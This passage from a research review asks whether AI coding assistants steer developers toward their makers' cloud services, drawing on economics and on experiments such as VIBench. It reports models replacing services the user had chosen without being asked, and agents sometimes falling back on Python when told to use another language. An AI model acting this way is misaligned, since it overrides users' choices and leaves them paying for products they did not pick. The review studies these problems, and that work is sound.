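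That is an argument for a narrower rule, but such a rule can also backfire. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) model a platform that favours its own products partly to stop too many other sellers from joining. If the law forbids this, the platform may instead raise its commission and deter too many sellers. They find that a ban typically helps when the platform sells few products of its own and does harm when it sells many.

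Economists also disagree about how often self-preferencing is harmful. Etro (2023), in *e‐Commerce platforms and self‐preferencing*, argues that in theory the conditions for harm are rarely met. He says that if independent sellers compete with one another, a marketplace gains from introducing and recommending its own version of a product only when consumers gain too. This applies the Chicago School's argument about a single monopoly profit to platforms.

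The comparison with coding assistants is weakest on commissions. A marketplace loses commission whenever it diverts a buyer from an outside seller, which makes favouritism expensive. An AI vendor may earn no commission when its assistant recommends an outside database, and so lose none by recommending its own. If such a vendor were banned from favouring its own database, it would also have no commission to raise to recover the lost revenue.

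### How a coding assistant differs from a broker or a search page

An assistant often gives one answer, whereas a search page lists several products that a user can compare. Amazon's Buy Box, the panel with the "Add to Cart" button, is a closer precedent because it makes one merchant the default. In *Steering in One Click*, Raval (2022) found that Amazon's algorithm substantially favours both its own retail arm and merchants that use its warehouses and delivery service. Favouring those merchants had much larger effects on the default price and on the share of outside merchants winning the Buy Box. An assistant could likewise favour independent tools that run on its vendor's cloud, and a test that counted only the vendor's own brands would miss this.

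In the models of advice, the customer hears a recommendation and then decides whether to follow it. That decision limits the bias, because an adviser who always names the same product gives customers no information about which one suits them. De Cornière and Taylor show that customers who know the adviser does this will do the opposite of what it recommends if the favoured seller also offers a worse deal. A coding agent can remove the decision by installing a database as it recommends it, so that the user can object only after noticing that there was a choice.

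Quality is also hard to judge in advance. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) say in *Misselling through Agents* that unsuitable sales are an especially severe problem for technically complex products. The rowing club may not learn that its database is expensive until bookings have grown, and by then nobody may connect the bill with the agent's original choice. This lowers *d* in the rule above.

The person who gets a coding agent's advice may not be the one who pays for the product it recommends. If a freelancer uses an agent to build a club's website and the club pays for the hosting, the club finds out that the hosting is expensive but has no subscription to the agent to cancel. The freelancer has a subscription but may remember only that the site was quick to build. The vendor therefore runs little risk of losing a subscriber by recommending expensive hosting, unless the club complains or the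 freelancer maintains the site for years.

Other features work in users' favour. A developer can open the same project in a rival assistant with one command and ask whether the database is a sensible choice, which is usually easier than getting a second opinion on a mortgage. Code that doesn't work also fails in front of the user, often within minutes, so a vendor that pushed a bad product would soon have to deal with complaints. This gives users less protection against overpriced products, because a database that works but costs twice as much as it should won't produce an error message.

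Users may also keep following an assistant they know is biased. De Cornière and Taylor point out that most Google searches have nothing to do with Google's other products, so it can be rational to trust the results even if a few are slanted. Most requests to a coding assistant, such as fixing a bug or writing a test, don't involve choosing a cloud service either. A vendor could favour its own products in the few that do without making the assistant much less useful.

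### A tilt without a motive

The rule at the start of this section describes a vendor that knowingly gives up quality for profit. An assistant can also favour its vendor's products without anyone having chosen to do this, so a tilt in its recommendations does not by itself show that anyone intended it.

In the earlier example, the vendor's database has a 0.42 chance of suiting the project and its rival has a 0.58 chance. One vendor sets *λ* so that its margin adds 0.20 to its database's score. A second vendor sets *λ* at zero, but its engineers used their own database in the model's practice tasks, and the model's estimate for that database is now 0.20 too high. Both assistants recommend the vendor's database, and would do so in any other project where its chance of suiting was above 0.40. An observer could not tell the two vendors apart from their recommendations, however many there were.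 A third vendor's agent might really work better with its own database because the company has tested the two together. The outsider's estimate of 0.42 would then be wrong, and the advice would be good.

Studies of other industries have the same difficulty. Waldfogel, in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found that Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher in its search results, on average, than others with similar basic characteristics. The difference could reflect favouritism or qualities that those characteristics leave out. Dellavigna and Hermle, in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, looked at film reviews in newspapers and magazines whose owners also owned film studios. They used a matching procedure based on the reviewers' reported preferences to separate the conflict of interest from shared taste, since a newspaper might praise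 its sister studio's films simply because its critics like that sort of film. They found no bias.

Comparing a vendor's coding assistant with models from companies that sell no cloud services can't fully show whether any preference for the vendor's products comes from the profit motive or from the model's greater exposure to them in training. The company that owns a database is also the one most likely to have trained its model on it. Comparing recommendations before and after a product launch has the same weakness, because the launch brings new documentation and practice tasks as well as a new source of profit.

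A bias that began by accident may last because it benefits the vendor. A company that finds its model sending customers to a competitor has a strong reason to fix it. The company has much less reason to fix a model that sends customers to its own cloud, and may not check whether this is happening. Over several rounds of training, it could remove the unprofitable biases and keep the profitable ones without anyone having decided to bias the assistant. Something similar could happen if the company tested several versions of a system prompt and kept whichever led to the most spending.

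Evidence of intention has to come from inside the company, such as an instruction to prefer its product, a training target that rewards doing so, or a message in which managers discuss the bias and decide to leave it. The skill in the unofficial copy of Claude Code's instructions that covers people who haven't yet chosen an AI platform is closer to such evidence than any count of recommendations. Its wording shows whom it was meant for, but not whether the aim was to win customers or to help people who had asked for an AI feature.

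## Experiments on which libraries, cloud providers and tools models prefer

When researchers repeat a request many times, language models keep choosing the same libraries, cloud services and other tools. The experiments that found this mostly compared a model's choices with an even split between products, or with a reference solution. They were not designed to test whether a model favours its own maker's products.

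### Google and Amazon in generated code

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) say in *The Invisible Hand* that their study began when one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug. The researcher was writing a program to control household devices by voice with Dragonfly, a free speech framework. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which they describe as a paid service. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and left Dragonfly in place.

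They then tested seven models: these two, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen-Plus. They collected 30 scenarios in which programs usually rely on outside code or services, such as taking payments or sending email, and found at least five options for each. Their 17,014 prompts covered six kinds of task. In one, the model wrote new Python code from a description. In the others, it was given code that already used a particular service and asked to debug it, translate it into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove useless lines. They identified the services in 591,083 answers, mainly from the libraries and web addresses in the code.

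For new code, they measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Suppose *n* providers appear in a scenario, and *x*ᵢ is the number of programs that use provider *i*, counting from the least used to the most used. The index is

*G* = Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ)

*G* is 0 if five providers each appear in 20 of 100 programs, and 0.64 if they appear in 0, 0, 10, 20 and 70. The highest possible score with five providers is 0.80, when one appears in all 100 programs and the others in none. Scores are hard to compare between scenarios because they also depend on how many providers are counted. Zhang and colleagues count every provider that any of the models used in a scenario, so if other models had used five more providers, the same 10, 20 and 70 would score 0.82.

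The median score was 0.80, and the models' averages ranged only from 0.77 to 0.82. Speech recognition was the most concentrated scenario, with Google's services in over 78% of all programs and 98.6% of DeepSeek's. Login services and file storage were among the least concentrated, with no provider in more than half of the programs for either.

A high score doesn't necessarily benefit a company. GPT-4o scored 0.85 for email because about 80% of its programs used SMTP, the open standard for sending email, which nobody sells.

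Google was the most common choice overall, ranking first in 8 to 13 of the 30 scenarios, depending on the model. But Google has a suitable service in 28 scenarios, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 scenarios where all three compete, most models favoured Amazon, with Google second. Between 35% and 51% of each model's programs in those scenarios used Google or Amazon services, and less than 8% used Microsoft's.

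The prompts may have affected these results. They used the term "open-source services", which describes few commercial clouds, and we don't know how the models interpreted it. The prompts were also limited to Python, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's customers may do more of their work in C#, a language Microsoft created.

### Replacing a service the user had chosen

When the prompt contained code that already used a service, the models replaced that service with another provider's in 2.0% of answers, or 11,582 cases, as happened in the Dragonfly incident. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this most often, at 3.9%, and DeepSeek and Llama least often, at 1.4%. Most replacements happened during debugging and translation, when models tend to rewrite the whole program. The rate was 0.3% when models were adding tests or features.

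If the risk were the same for every request, a developer who made 50 requests would have a 64% chance of at least one replacement. But the risk varied widely between services. The models replaced Vercel's hosting in 16% of cases but never replaced Twilio's messaging service or the MongoDB database, although each appeared in more than 4,000 cases.

Google gained the most, with 14.9% of replacements, and Microsoft lost the most, with 11.5%. Most replacements therefore went to a wide range of other providers and free libraries. The replacement rate was highest for drawing charts, at 12.1%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may swap a paid service for a simpler free library in these tasks.

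Some replacements are hard to defend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a program that used IBM's translation service and was missing one line. Instead of restoring the line, it rewrote the program to use Google's services. Other replacements may have improved the code. GPT-4o had been asked to write each starting program around a named service, which didn't always suit the job. One program used a colour score from Google's image-analysis service to decide how much to compress a picture. When asked to remove a useless loop from it, GPT-4o also replaced Google's service with an ordinary imaging library. That seems a more sensible way to compress a picture, though nobody had asked for the change.

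Zhang and colleagues also showed some of these answers to 50 people with at least two years of experience in software or AI, who said in 87% of votes that the model had followed the request acceptably. When the researchers then pointed out the replacement in the Dragonfly case, 66% called it unnecessary and 60% said it undermined the user's right to choose. The participants were reading someone else's code and would not have to pay for the new service, so they had less reason to check than a developer working on their own project. Still, the votes show that readers can easily miss a change of provider in code that looks right.

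### Asking the model to be fair

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether users can avoid this by adding an instruction. They tried seven instructions on a smaller set of prompts, deliberately including many that had already triggered replacements. The rates below, averaged across the seven models, are therefore far above 2%.

| Added instruction | Answers that replaced the user's service |
|---|---|
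| None | 29.9% |
| Think step by step | 26.8% |
| Answer quickly | 43.7% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 43.6% |
| Do not change the service | 19.9% |
| Use this service (named) | 10.0% |

Asking for fairness and asking for speed both made replacement more common, so the mention of fairness is probably not the cause. Only instructions about the service itself helped much. Naming the service worked best, but it still failed in one answer out of ten on prompts chosen to be difficult.

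The models' choices in new code were harder to change. General appeals to fairness or careful thought barely changed the Gini index. Asking for five versions of the program, each with a different provider, lowered it by 0.10 on average, but the user then has to read five programs and choose one.

### NumPy, Python and advice the models don't follow

Many of the strongest preferences are for free software. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 short Python tasks and told them to use at least one external library of their choice. The models included GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Claude 3.5 and several open models. The newest dated from late 2024.

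All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. In 35% to 45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it. For example, one task was to make lists of random whole numbers and find the average of each, which Python can do without an outside library.

A reference solution is only one way to do a task, though, so a program that departs from it is not necessarily worse. The instruction to use an outside library might also have encouraged the models to use libraries they didn't need. Twist and colleagues tested this on two models by making the instruction optional and then removing it, and found much the same preferences. Use of outside libraries fell noticeably only when the models were told to avoid them unless strictly necessary.

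Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries, which Twist and colleagues consider surprisingly few. The reference solutions used 34, so this count is weak evidence that models favour a narrow range of libraries. The comparisons of rival libraries are stronger evidence. Models used pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions that was gaining stars on GitHub twice as fast. (Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow.) In a separate test, where models wrote the initial code for a web server, 88% of answers used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, released in 2018. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, chose FastAPI more often than Flask.

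Twist and colleagues also let models choose the programming language for five projects where speed or close control of the hardware matters, such as a trading platform that must react with very little delay. Python is usually a poor choice for such work because it runs more slowly than languages such as C++ and Rust. Across eight models, Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust.

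The models often did not use the options they ranked highest. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rank languages for the trading platform, it put C++ first and Python fifth, but it wrote all 100 of its programs in Python. The language a model ranked first was also the one it used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch for providers, with a model's ranking significantly related to how often it used each provider in only 8% of cases. An assistant may therefore recommend one database when a developer asks which is best, but use another in the code it writes.

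A simple change to the prompt reduced the mismatch. When Twist and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to list suitable languages before writing the trading platform, it used C++ every time. This suggests that the preference for Python was partly a default that listing the options first could override. Many newer models reason before they answer, so they may show a smaller mismatch than the models in the study.

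Newer models still show some preference for Python. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes tests of five recent models, working as agents, on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote code that would not compile, and they sometimes built a first version in Python to avoid the required language. The agents were told which language to use, so the tests can't show which one they would have chosen.

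### How popular tools could become more popular

Models may also use some tools better than others, which would give developers a reason to accept the tools a model prefers. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming problems from LeetCode, a site that checks answers automatically, to solve in nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, solved 80% at the first attempt in Python, 71% in Rust, 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket. In Erlang and Racket, most of the failed programs did not compile.

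They then had three coding assistants build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library catalogue, with six combinations of frameworks. A framework is a large library that gives a whole application its structure. The experimenters wrote no code and only pasted error messages back into the chat. Established combinations, such as React with Express, often worked within three attempts. Svelte with FastAPI, and SolidJS with Actix, often needed more than five attempts or never worked.

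Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to popularity, but current popularity doesn't explain all of it. Svelte and FastAPI each had about as many GitHub stars as Django, an older framework that did well, but far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site. The amount of old code and discussion available for training may therefore matter more than how many developers like a framework today.

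Gu and colleagues propose that this produces a feedback loop. Models write better code for popular tools because they have seen more examples, so developers who rely on models choose those tools, and their projects become training examples for later models. The term "Matthew effect" comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew which says that those who have much will receive more.

An invented example shows how the loop could work. Suppose two frameworks, A and B, are equally good, and 70% of existing projects use A. Developers try each framework in proportion to its share. The assistant's chance of success is 50% plus half the framework's share, and developers abandon the projects where it fails. The next assistant is trained on the finished projects, which also determine each framework's share in the next round.

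| Round | Projects that start with A | Success with A | Success with B | A's share of finished projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% | 62% | 81% |
| 3 | 81% | 91% | 59% | 87% |

A gains 17 percentage points in three rounds although it is no better than B. This gain depends heavily on the gap in success rates. If a stronger assistant's success rate were 90% plus a tenth of the framework's share, A would rise only from 70% to 71% in the first round. With equal success rates, A would stay at 70%.

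Gu and colleagues measured only the success rates in this loop. Their prompts named the language or frameworks, so they did not test what the models would choose, and they did not follow developers to see whether anyone changed tools. They accept that nobody has separated the effect of AI from the advantages that popular tools already had. The gap may also close faster for some languages than for others. Qwen3-Turbo, the weakest model for Rust, solved 2% of the puzzles in Rust and 37% in Python, whereas DeepSeek-V3's Rust score was within nine points of its Python score. DeepSeek-V3 was still far behind in Erlang and Racket.

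### Choosing between tools that do the same job

An agent can also choose an outside service from a list, such as a marketplace of tools. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied this choice with seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They assembled ten groups of five services that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once.

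The researchers measured bias as the distance from an even split. If *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that go to service *i*, out of *K* services, the distance is

*δ* = ½ Σ|*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

*δ* is the share of a model's choices that would have to move to make the split even. If a model gives one of five services 60% of its choices and the others 10% each, *δ* is 0.40. Each model's score is the average of two *δ* values, one for the services and one for positions in the list. The scores ranged from 0.25 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's choices were skewed more by position (0.50) than by service (0.25). A company that controls the order of such a list could therefore steer some models without retraining them.

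The best single predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the user's request, although all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each group, about a third of Gemini's choices shifted. Changing only the names had less effect.

Blankenstein and colleagues also tested whether training can create a preference. They took a small Qwen3 model that chose one language-detection service in only 0.6% of cases and trained it further on 3.5 million tokens (fragments of text) full of details about that service. The model then chose the service in 12.8% of cases, still below the 20% that an even split would give. Almost all of the increase came in the first third of the training. The experiment shows that a vendor could shift a model towards its own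 service by training it on a lot of material about that service, with no instruction to recommend it.

In the proposed fix, a second model removes the tools that can't do the job, and the program picks at random from the rest. The second model almost never let through an unsuitable tool, but it wrongly removed about 11% of the suitable ones. The method made GPT-4.1 mini's choices much more even.

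Blankenstein and colleagues grouped services by what they do, but those with the same function can differ in price, speed or reliability. Their measure counts any departure from an even split as bias, even if the model picked the more reliable service. Picking at random makes sense for a single weather forecast if the services are interchangeable. It would be worse for the rowing club, whose database has to work with its login service for years. Random choice would also weaken providers' incentive to compete, as equal recommendations did in De Cornière and Taylor's model.

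### Whether popularity is a fair guide to quality

A preference for popular tools may be good judgement. A widely used library has probably had more of its bugs found and fixed, and people who know it are easier to find. If the volunteer who built the club's site leaves, a successor is more likely to know Flask than a framework from last year. Twist and colleagues list readable code, reliable programs and faster prototyping among the benefits of familiar choices. Gu and colleagues' results also suggest a good reason for an assistant to avoid tools it uses badly.

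This defence works well for many library choices, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. In the code the models wrote for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was over 30%, but Azure's was only 2%. Market share is a rough comparison, because it counts spending by all customers, including large companies that may write little Python. Still, a model that followed popularity would probably have chosen Azure more than 2% of the time.

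Popular languages also don't suit every job. Python is very popular, but the models' own rankings put it below C++ for a trading platform. Training data reflects past popularity, so it will favour Flask for some time even if most developers have moved to FastAPI. A service's position in a list is unrelated to its quality or popularity.

If assistants start choosing tools for most new projects, popularity will also become less useful as evidence of quality. At present, if a library has a million users, many people probably tried it and were satisfied. If most of those users had accepted an assistant's default, the library's popularity would mainly reflect the assistant's training.

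### Preferences and ownership

These experiments give good evidence that models' preferences are concentrated and stable. Blankenstein and colleagues' scores barely changed across three separate runs, and Twist and colleagues found the same favourite libraries under several versions of their prompt. However, the preferences are stable only while the model's input stays much the same. A new tool description or a request to compare languages first could change them.

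The evidence on self-preferencing is much weaker. NumPy and Python are free, so the preference for them doesn't show whether models favour their own vendors' products. Gemini 1.5 Flash's results look more suspicious. It favoured Google in 8 of the 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete, and used Google's services 2.4 times as often as Amazon's. When it replaced a service in those scenarios, it switched to a Google service in 22.5% of cases, the highest rate of any model.

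But Llama also preferred Google to Amazon, and its maker, Meta, does not sell a rival cloud. OpenAI's models rarely chose Microsoft, although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. In Blankenstein and colleagues' tests, models from competing companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba) also mostly favoured the same services, with GPT-3.5 an exception. Similar training data would explain this better than their makers' separate commercial interests.

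Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have put high-quality examples of its own services into Gemini's training data, deliberately or not. Their results can't show whether this happened, because their study wasn't designed to compare affiliated models with a baseline of unaffiliated ones. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to make that comparison.

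## An experiment on whether models favour their own maker's services

Catal and colleagues gave two groups of models the same programming tasks in a benchmark called VIBench. Ten were affiliated models, whose makers own or are closely tied to a provider the model could choose. The other three were control models, with no known tie to any of those providers. An affiliated model's "vertical integration bias" is the rate at which it picks its own provider minus the rate at which the control models pick that provider. The subtraction removes much of the effect of a provider's general popularity.

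### Twenty jobs that several clouds can do

The experiment tested two affiliated models each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, usually a flagship and a cheaper version. Catal and colleagues counted OpenAI's models as tied to Microsoft. The controls were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

Each of the 20 scenarios is a job that a Python program might hand to an outside service, such as signing in users, storing files, translating text or passing messages between parts of an application. The researchers checked official documentation to confirm that several providers sold a comparable service. For a document database, the options included Amazon's DynamoDB, Google's Firestore, Microsoft's Cosmos DB, Alibaba's Tablestore and IBM's Cloudant. Each scenario has four subtasks, which for the database are saving, fetching, searching for and updating a record.

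Each model was given the 80 subtasks in three forms. The first described the job in a sentence and asked for "one concrete third-party managed service or hosted API." The second gave a partly written program with gaps where the provider's code would go. The third listed documented options in random order and said that other services were also allowed. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing 1,200 programs per model and 15,600 across the 13 models.

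Seven of the affiliated models and all three controls could also work as agents, and these ran in OpenCode, an open-source agent program with no tie to a model maker. Each run produced a project of ten files: four core files that did the same jobs as the four subtasks, two helper files of shared code, and four later files that did unrelated jobs. In the messaging scenario, for example, the core files sent and received messages, while the later files summarised results, checked text for unsafe content, translated it and stored records. Each model completed five runs per scenario with a plain prompt and five with a list of options, for 2,000 runs in all.

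### From generated code to a score

The experiment used keyword rules to find signs of a provider in each file, such as the name of its SDK or a web address. A file that used only Google's services earned Google one point. A file that used both Google's and Amazon's earned each company half a point, and a file with no recognisable provider earned no points for any company.

Let *p*(*m*, *s*) be the share of points that model *m* gives its own provider in scenario *s*, and let *c*(*s*) be the control models' average share for that same provider. The bias is

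*B* = Σ *w*(*s*) [*p*(*m*, *s*) − *c*(*s*)]

where *w*(*s*) is the share of the model's files that belong to scenario *s*. In the direct test every scenario has the same number of answers, so *B* is a plain average over the scenarios.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Google 47.0% of its points when it answered directly. DeepSeek gave Google 32.0%, Mistral 33.7% and Grok 18.9%, an average of 28.2%. The difference of 18.8 percentage points is the bias that Catal and colleagues report for Gemini.

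One of the messaging tasks shows why the subtraction matters. Every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's. Gemini gets no score for choosing Google because the controls did the same, but Amazon's models get a score for choosing Amazon.

To check the keyword rules, two of the researchers independently labelled the same 400 samples of generated code. They agreed on 93% and resolved their disagreements on the rest. They then used the labels to refine the rules, and the revised rules matched the labels on 397 of the 400 samples. The rules may do slightly worse on new code, since the researchers tuned and tested them on the same samples. Errors in the rules would create a false appearance of bias only if they affected affiliated models and controls differently.

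### Direct answers and agent runs

The table shows each affiliated model's bias in percentage points. Every figure except the direct results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus is statistically significant, meaning chance variation between prompts or runs is unlikely to explain it.

| Model | Maker | Direct answers | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
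| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |

Six of the ten models favoured their own provider when they answered directly, and two chose it less often than the controls did. The average difference across all ten was only +3.0 points. Google's two models went in opposite directions, and so did Amazon's, which is hard to reconcile with a company-wide policy of steering developers.

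IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM in 3.2% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for the controls. The difference is significant, but both rates are low, and Granite chose Google in 41.7% of its answers.

Catal and colleagues tested seven of the ten models as agents, and all seven favoured their own provider, by an average of 16.7 points. The same seven had averaged 5.4 points in direct answers. The agent tests did not include Nova-2 Lite, which had the most negative result in direct answers, so the agent results may look more uniform than they would have with all ten models.

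A model's bias can also rise because the controls choose its affiliated services less often. GPT-5.4 chose Microsoft or OpenAI services slightly less often as an agent (26.8%) than in direct answers (27.7%), but its bias rose because the controls' average for those services fell from 27.2% to 19.9%. The Google models, by contrast, chose Google more often as agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash rising from 47.0% to 71.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 23.8% to 48.5%.

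A ten-file project is also a bigger task than a single program, which might itself have changed the models' choices. To check, Catal and colleagues asked three models to write all ten files in one reply, without an agent's tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose Google in 43% of the core files, compared with 79% as an agent given the same kind of prompt. Nova Pro chose Amazon in 23%, compared with 70% as an agent. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate was only six points higher as an agent. Project size therefore doesn't explain the rise for Gemini and Nova Pro. Nor does a tendency to stay consistent with earlier files, because a model writing one long reply can also draw on the files it has already written.

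The researchers also repeated the agent test in another agent program, the OpenAI Agents SDK. The large biases remained, though some were smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 37.2 points, Nova Pro's 22.9 and GPT-5.4 Mini's 14.5. The small biases mostly disappeared, with IBM's model at +0.2 and Alibaba's at −0.9. OpenAI's models did not favour Microsoft and OpenAI significantly more in OpenAI's own program than in OpenCode.

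### Listing the alternatives

If models use their maker's services because they fail to recall others, giving them a list of alternatives should make them do so less often. In VIBench, the effect of a list depended on the model and on whether it was working as an agent.

| Model | Direct, plain prompt | Direct, options listed | Agent, plain prompt | Agent, options listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +30.9 | −3.5 | +39.3 | +39.1 |
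| GPT-5.4 Mini | +1.0 | +9.1 | +22.8 | +13.5 |
| Nova Pro | +4.9 | +16.8 | +51.0 | +10.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +6.5 |

The list removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias in direct answers but made no difference in agent runs. For Nova Pro, the list removed most of the bias in agent runs but increased it in direct answers. Alibaba's models showed bias only when they saw a list. The models hardly ever chose Alibaba's cloud unprompted, so the list may have had an effect simply by naming it.

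The order of the list strongly affected which provider agents chose. Catal and colleagues moved the affiliated provider to different positions and pooled the results for several models. The agents chose that provider 67% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came last. When the researchers left it off the list, the rate fell to 0.7%, even though the prompt still allowed other services. Order had no consistent effect on direct answers. IBM's model chose IBM more often when it came first, but Nova Pro chose Amazon more often when it came last.

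The 37-point gap between first and last place is almost as large as the highest overall bias of any model, which was 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent. A vendor that decides which services its agent sees, and in what order, could therefore have more influence than most of these models' built-in preferences do.

### The first file and the ones after it

A developer who starts with one provider may end up using it for everything. Catal and colleagues call this "cascade lock-in". To measure it, they count how often the first core file uses the model's own provider and, in those runs, calculate the share of the four later files that also use it. The later files do unrelated jobs and could use any provider.

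In one set of runs, for a program that records and searches its own logs, Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all used Amazon services for the four core files. Nova Pro also used Amazon services to summarise incidents, translate messages, check text and make the logs searchable by meaning, but DeepSeek and Grok didn't use them for any of those jobs.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest persistence, 90.3%, but this rate covers only runs that started with Google. Those made up 75.6% of the runs with a recognisable provider in the first file. Multiplying the two rates gives 68%, the share of all later files that used Google in a project that started with Google. The same calculation also changes the results for other models.

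| Model | First file uses own provider | Later files then use it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.6% | 90.3% | 68% |
| Nova Pro | 56.5% | 66.1% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.9% | 79.3% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% | 51.2% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 58.8% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 4.5% | 77.8% | 4% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 4.3% | 14.3% | 1% |

Qwen's persistence looks high but comes from nine runs, and Alibaba rarely got that far.

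Control models also tend to stay with the provider they start with. Catal and colleagues looked at scenarios and prompts where an affiliated model and all three controls had each started with the same provider at least once. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google for 92% of the later files, while the controls used it for 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly differed from the controls, at 49% against 47%.

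These figures could mean that the first choice influences the later ones, or that the model would have chosen Google for every job anyway. To separate these explanations, the researchers supplied the first file themselves, written for Google, Amazon, or Microsoft and OpenAI. When that file used the model's own provider, 78% of the later files did too. When it used a competitor, 50% of the later files used the same competitor, and three-quarters of the rest used the model's own provider.

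Together, those rates mean that the model used its own provider in about 37% of the later files when the project started with a competitor, and 78% when it started with the model's own provider. So the first choice has a large effect, but some preference for the model's own provider remains. An instruction naming the first file's provider worked a little better than supplying the code. When the instruction named a competitor, the model used its own provider in about 25% of the later files.

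A model that is told in advance about the translation and text-checking tasks might also choose its first provider to suit them. Catal and colleagues tested this by giving out the tasks one at a time, with no information about later ones. Persistence fell from 95% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 95% to 87% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and barely changed for Nova Pro. Planning ahead may explain some of the persistence, but most of it remained when the models couldn't plan ahead.

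Staying with one provider is often sensible, because it saves opening and managing another account. The later files in VIBench do unrelated things, but a developer might still want them all to use the same provider. The experiment can't show how often developers would welcome a model staying with one provider, since nobody asked for a single provider or objected to one.

### Whether affiliation explains the difference

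The baseline comes from only three control models, and their results differed. When run as agents, Mistral chose Google 41.8% of the time, while Grok chose it 17.8% of the time. The statistical tests account for variation between prompts and runs but not between control models, so three other models could have given a different baseline.

We can judge how much this matters by treating each control as if it were affiliated and comparing it with the other two. In agent runs, Mistral then has an apparent bias of 14.4 points towards Google, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16.3. DeepSeek has an apparent bias of 8.0 points towards Microsoft and OpenAI, more than GPT-5.4's 6.9. In direct answers, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Google 44.7% of the time, which is 16.5 points above the controls and not far below Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models can evidently differ by this much for reasons unrelated to who owns them.

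The largest agent results are harder to explain that way. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google 71.4% of the time, while no model from outside Google did so more than 41.8% of the time. Nova Pro chose Amazon 53.1% of the time, and the next highest rate was Grok's, at 28.4%.

The overall pattern also suggests that affiliation affects which provider a model chooses. For each of the five providers, the model that chose it most often was one of its own, both in direct answers and in agent runs. In the direct test, each provider had two of the 13 models. If affiliation made no difference and the five results were independent, the chance of this happening for all five providers would be about 1 in 11,600. The results aren't fully independent, because a model that often chooses Google has fewer choices left for Amazon, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

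DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which make the control models, also sell access to their models, and one scenario asks for a program that calls a language model over the internet. If a control model favoured its own maker in that scenario, it would lower the baseline for Google and OpenAI and make their models look more biased. Each scenario carries about a twentieth of the weight, so this could add at most a few points to the measured bias. That would hardly affect the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash but could matter for GPT-5.4.

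Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent, "causal self-preferencing" or any particular mechanism inside the models. They also accept that services listed as alternatives may differ in popularity, maturity and exact function. The control models correct for this only if those differences affect their choices and the affiliated models' choices in the same way.

### OpenAI's tie to Microsoft

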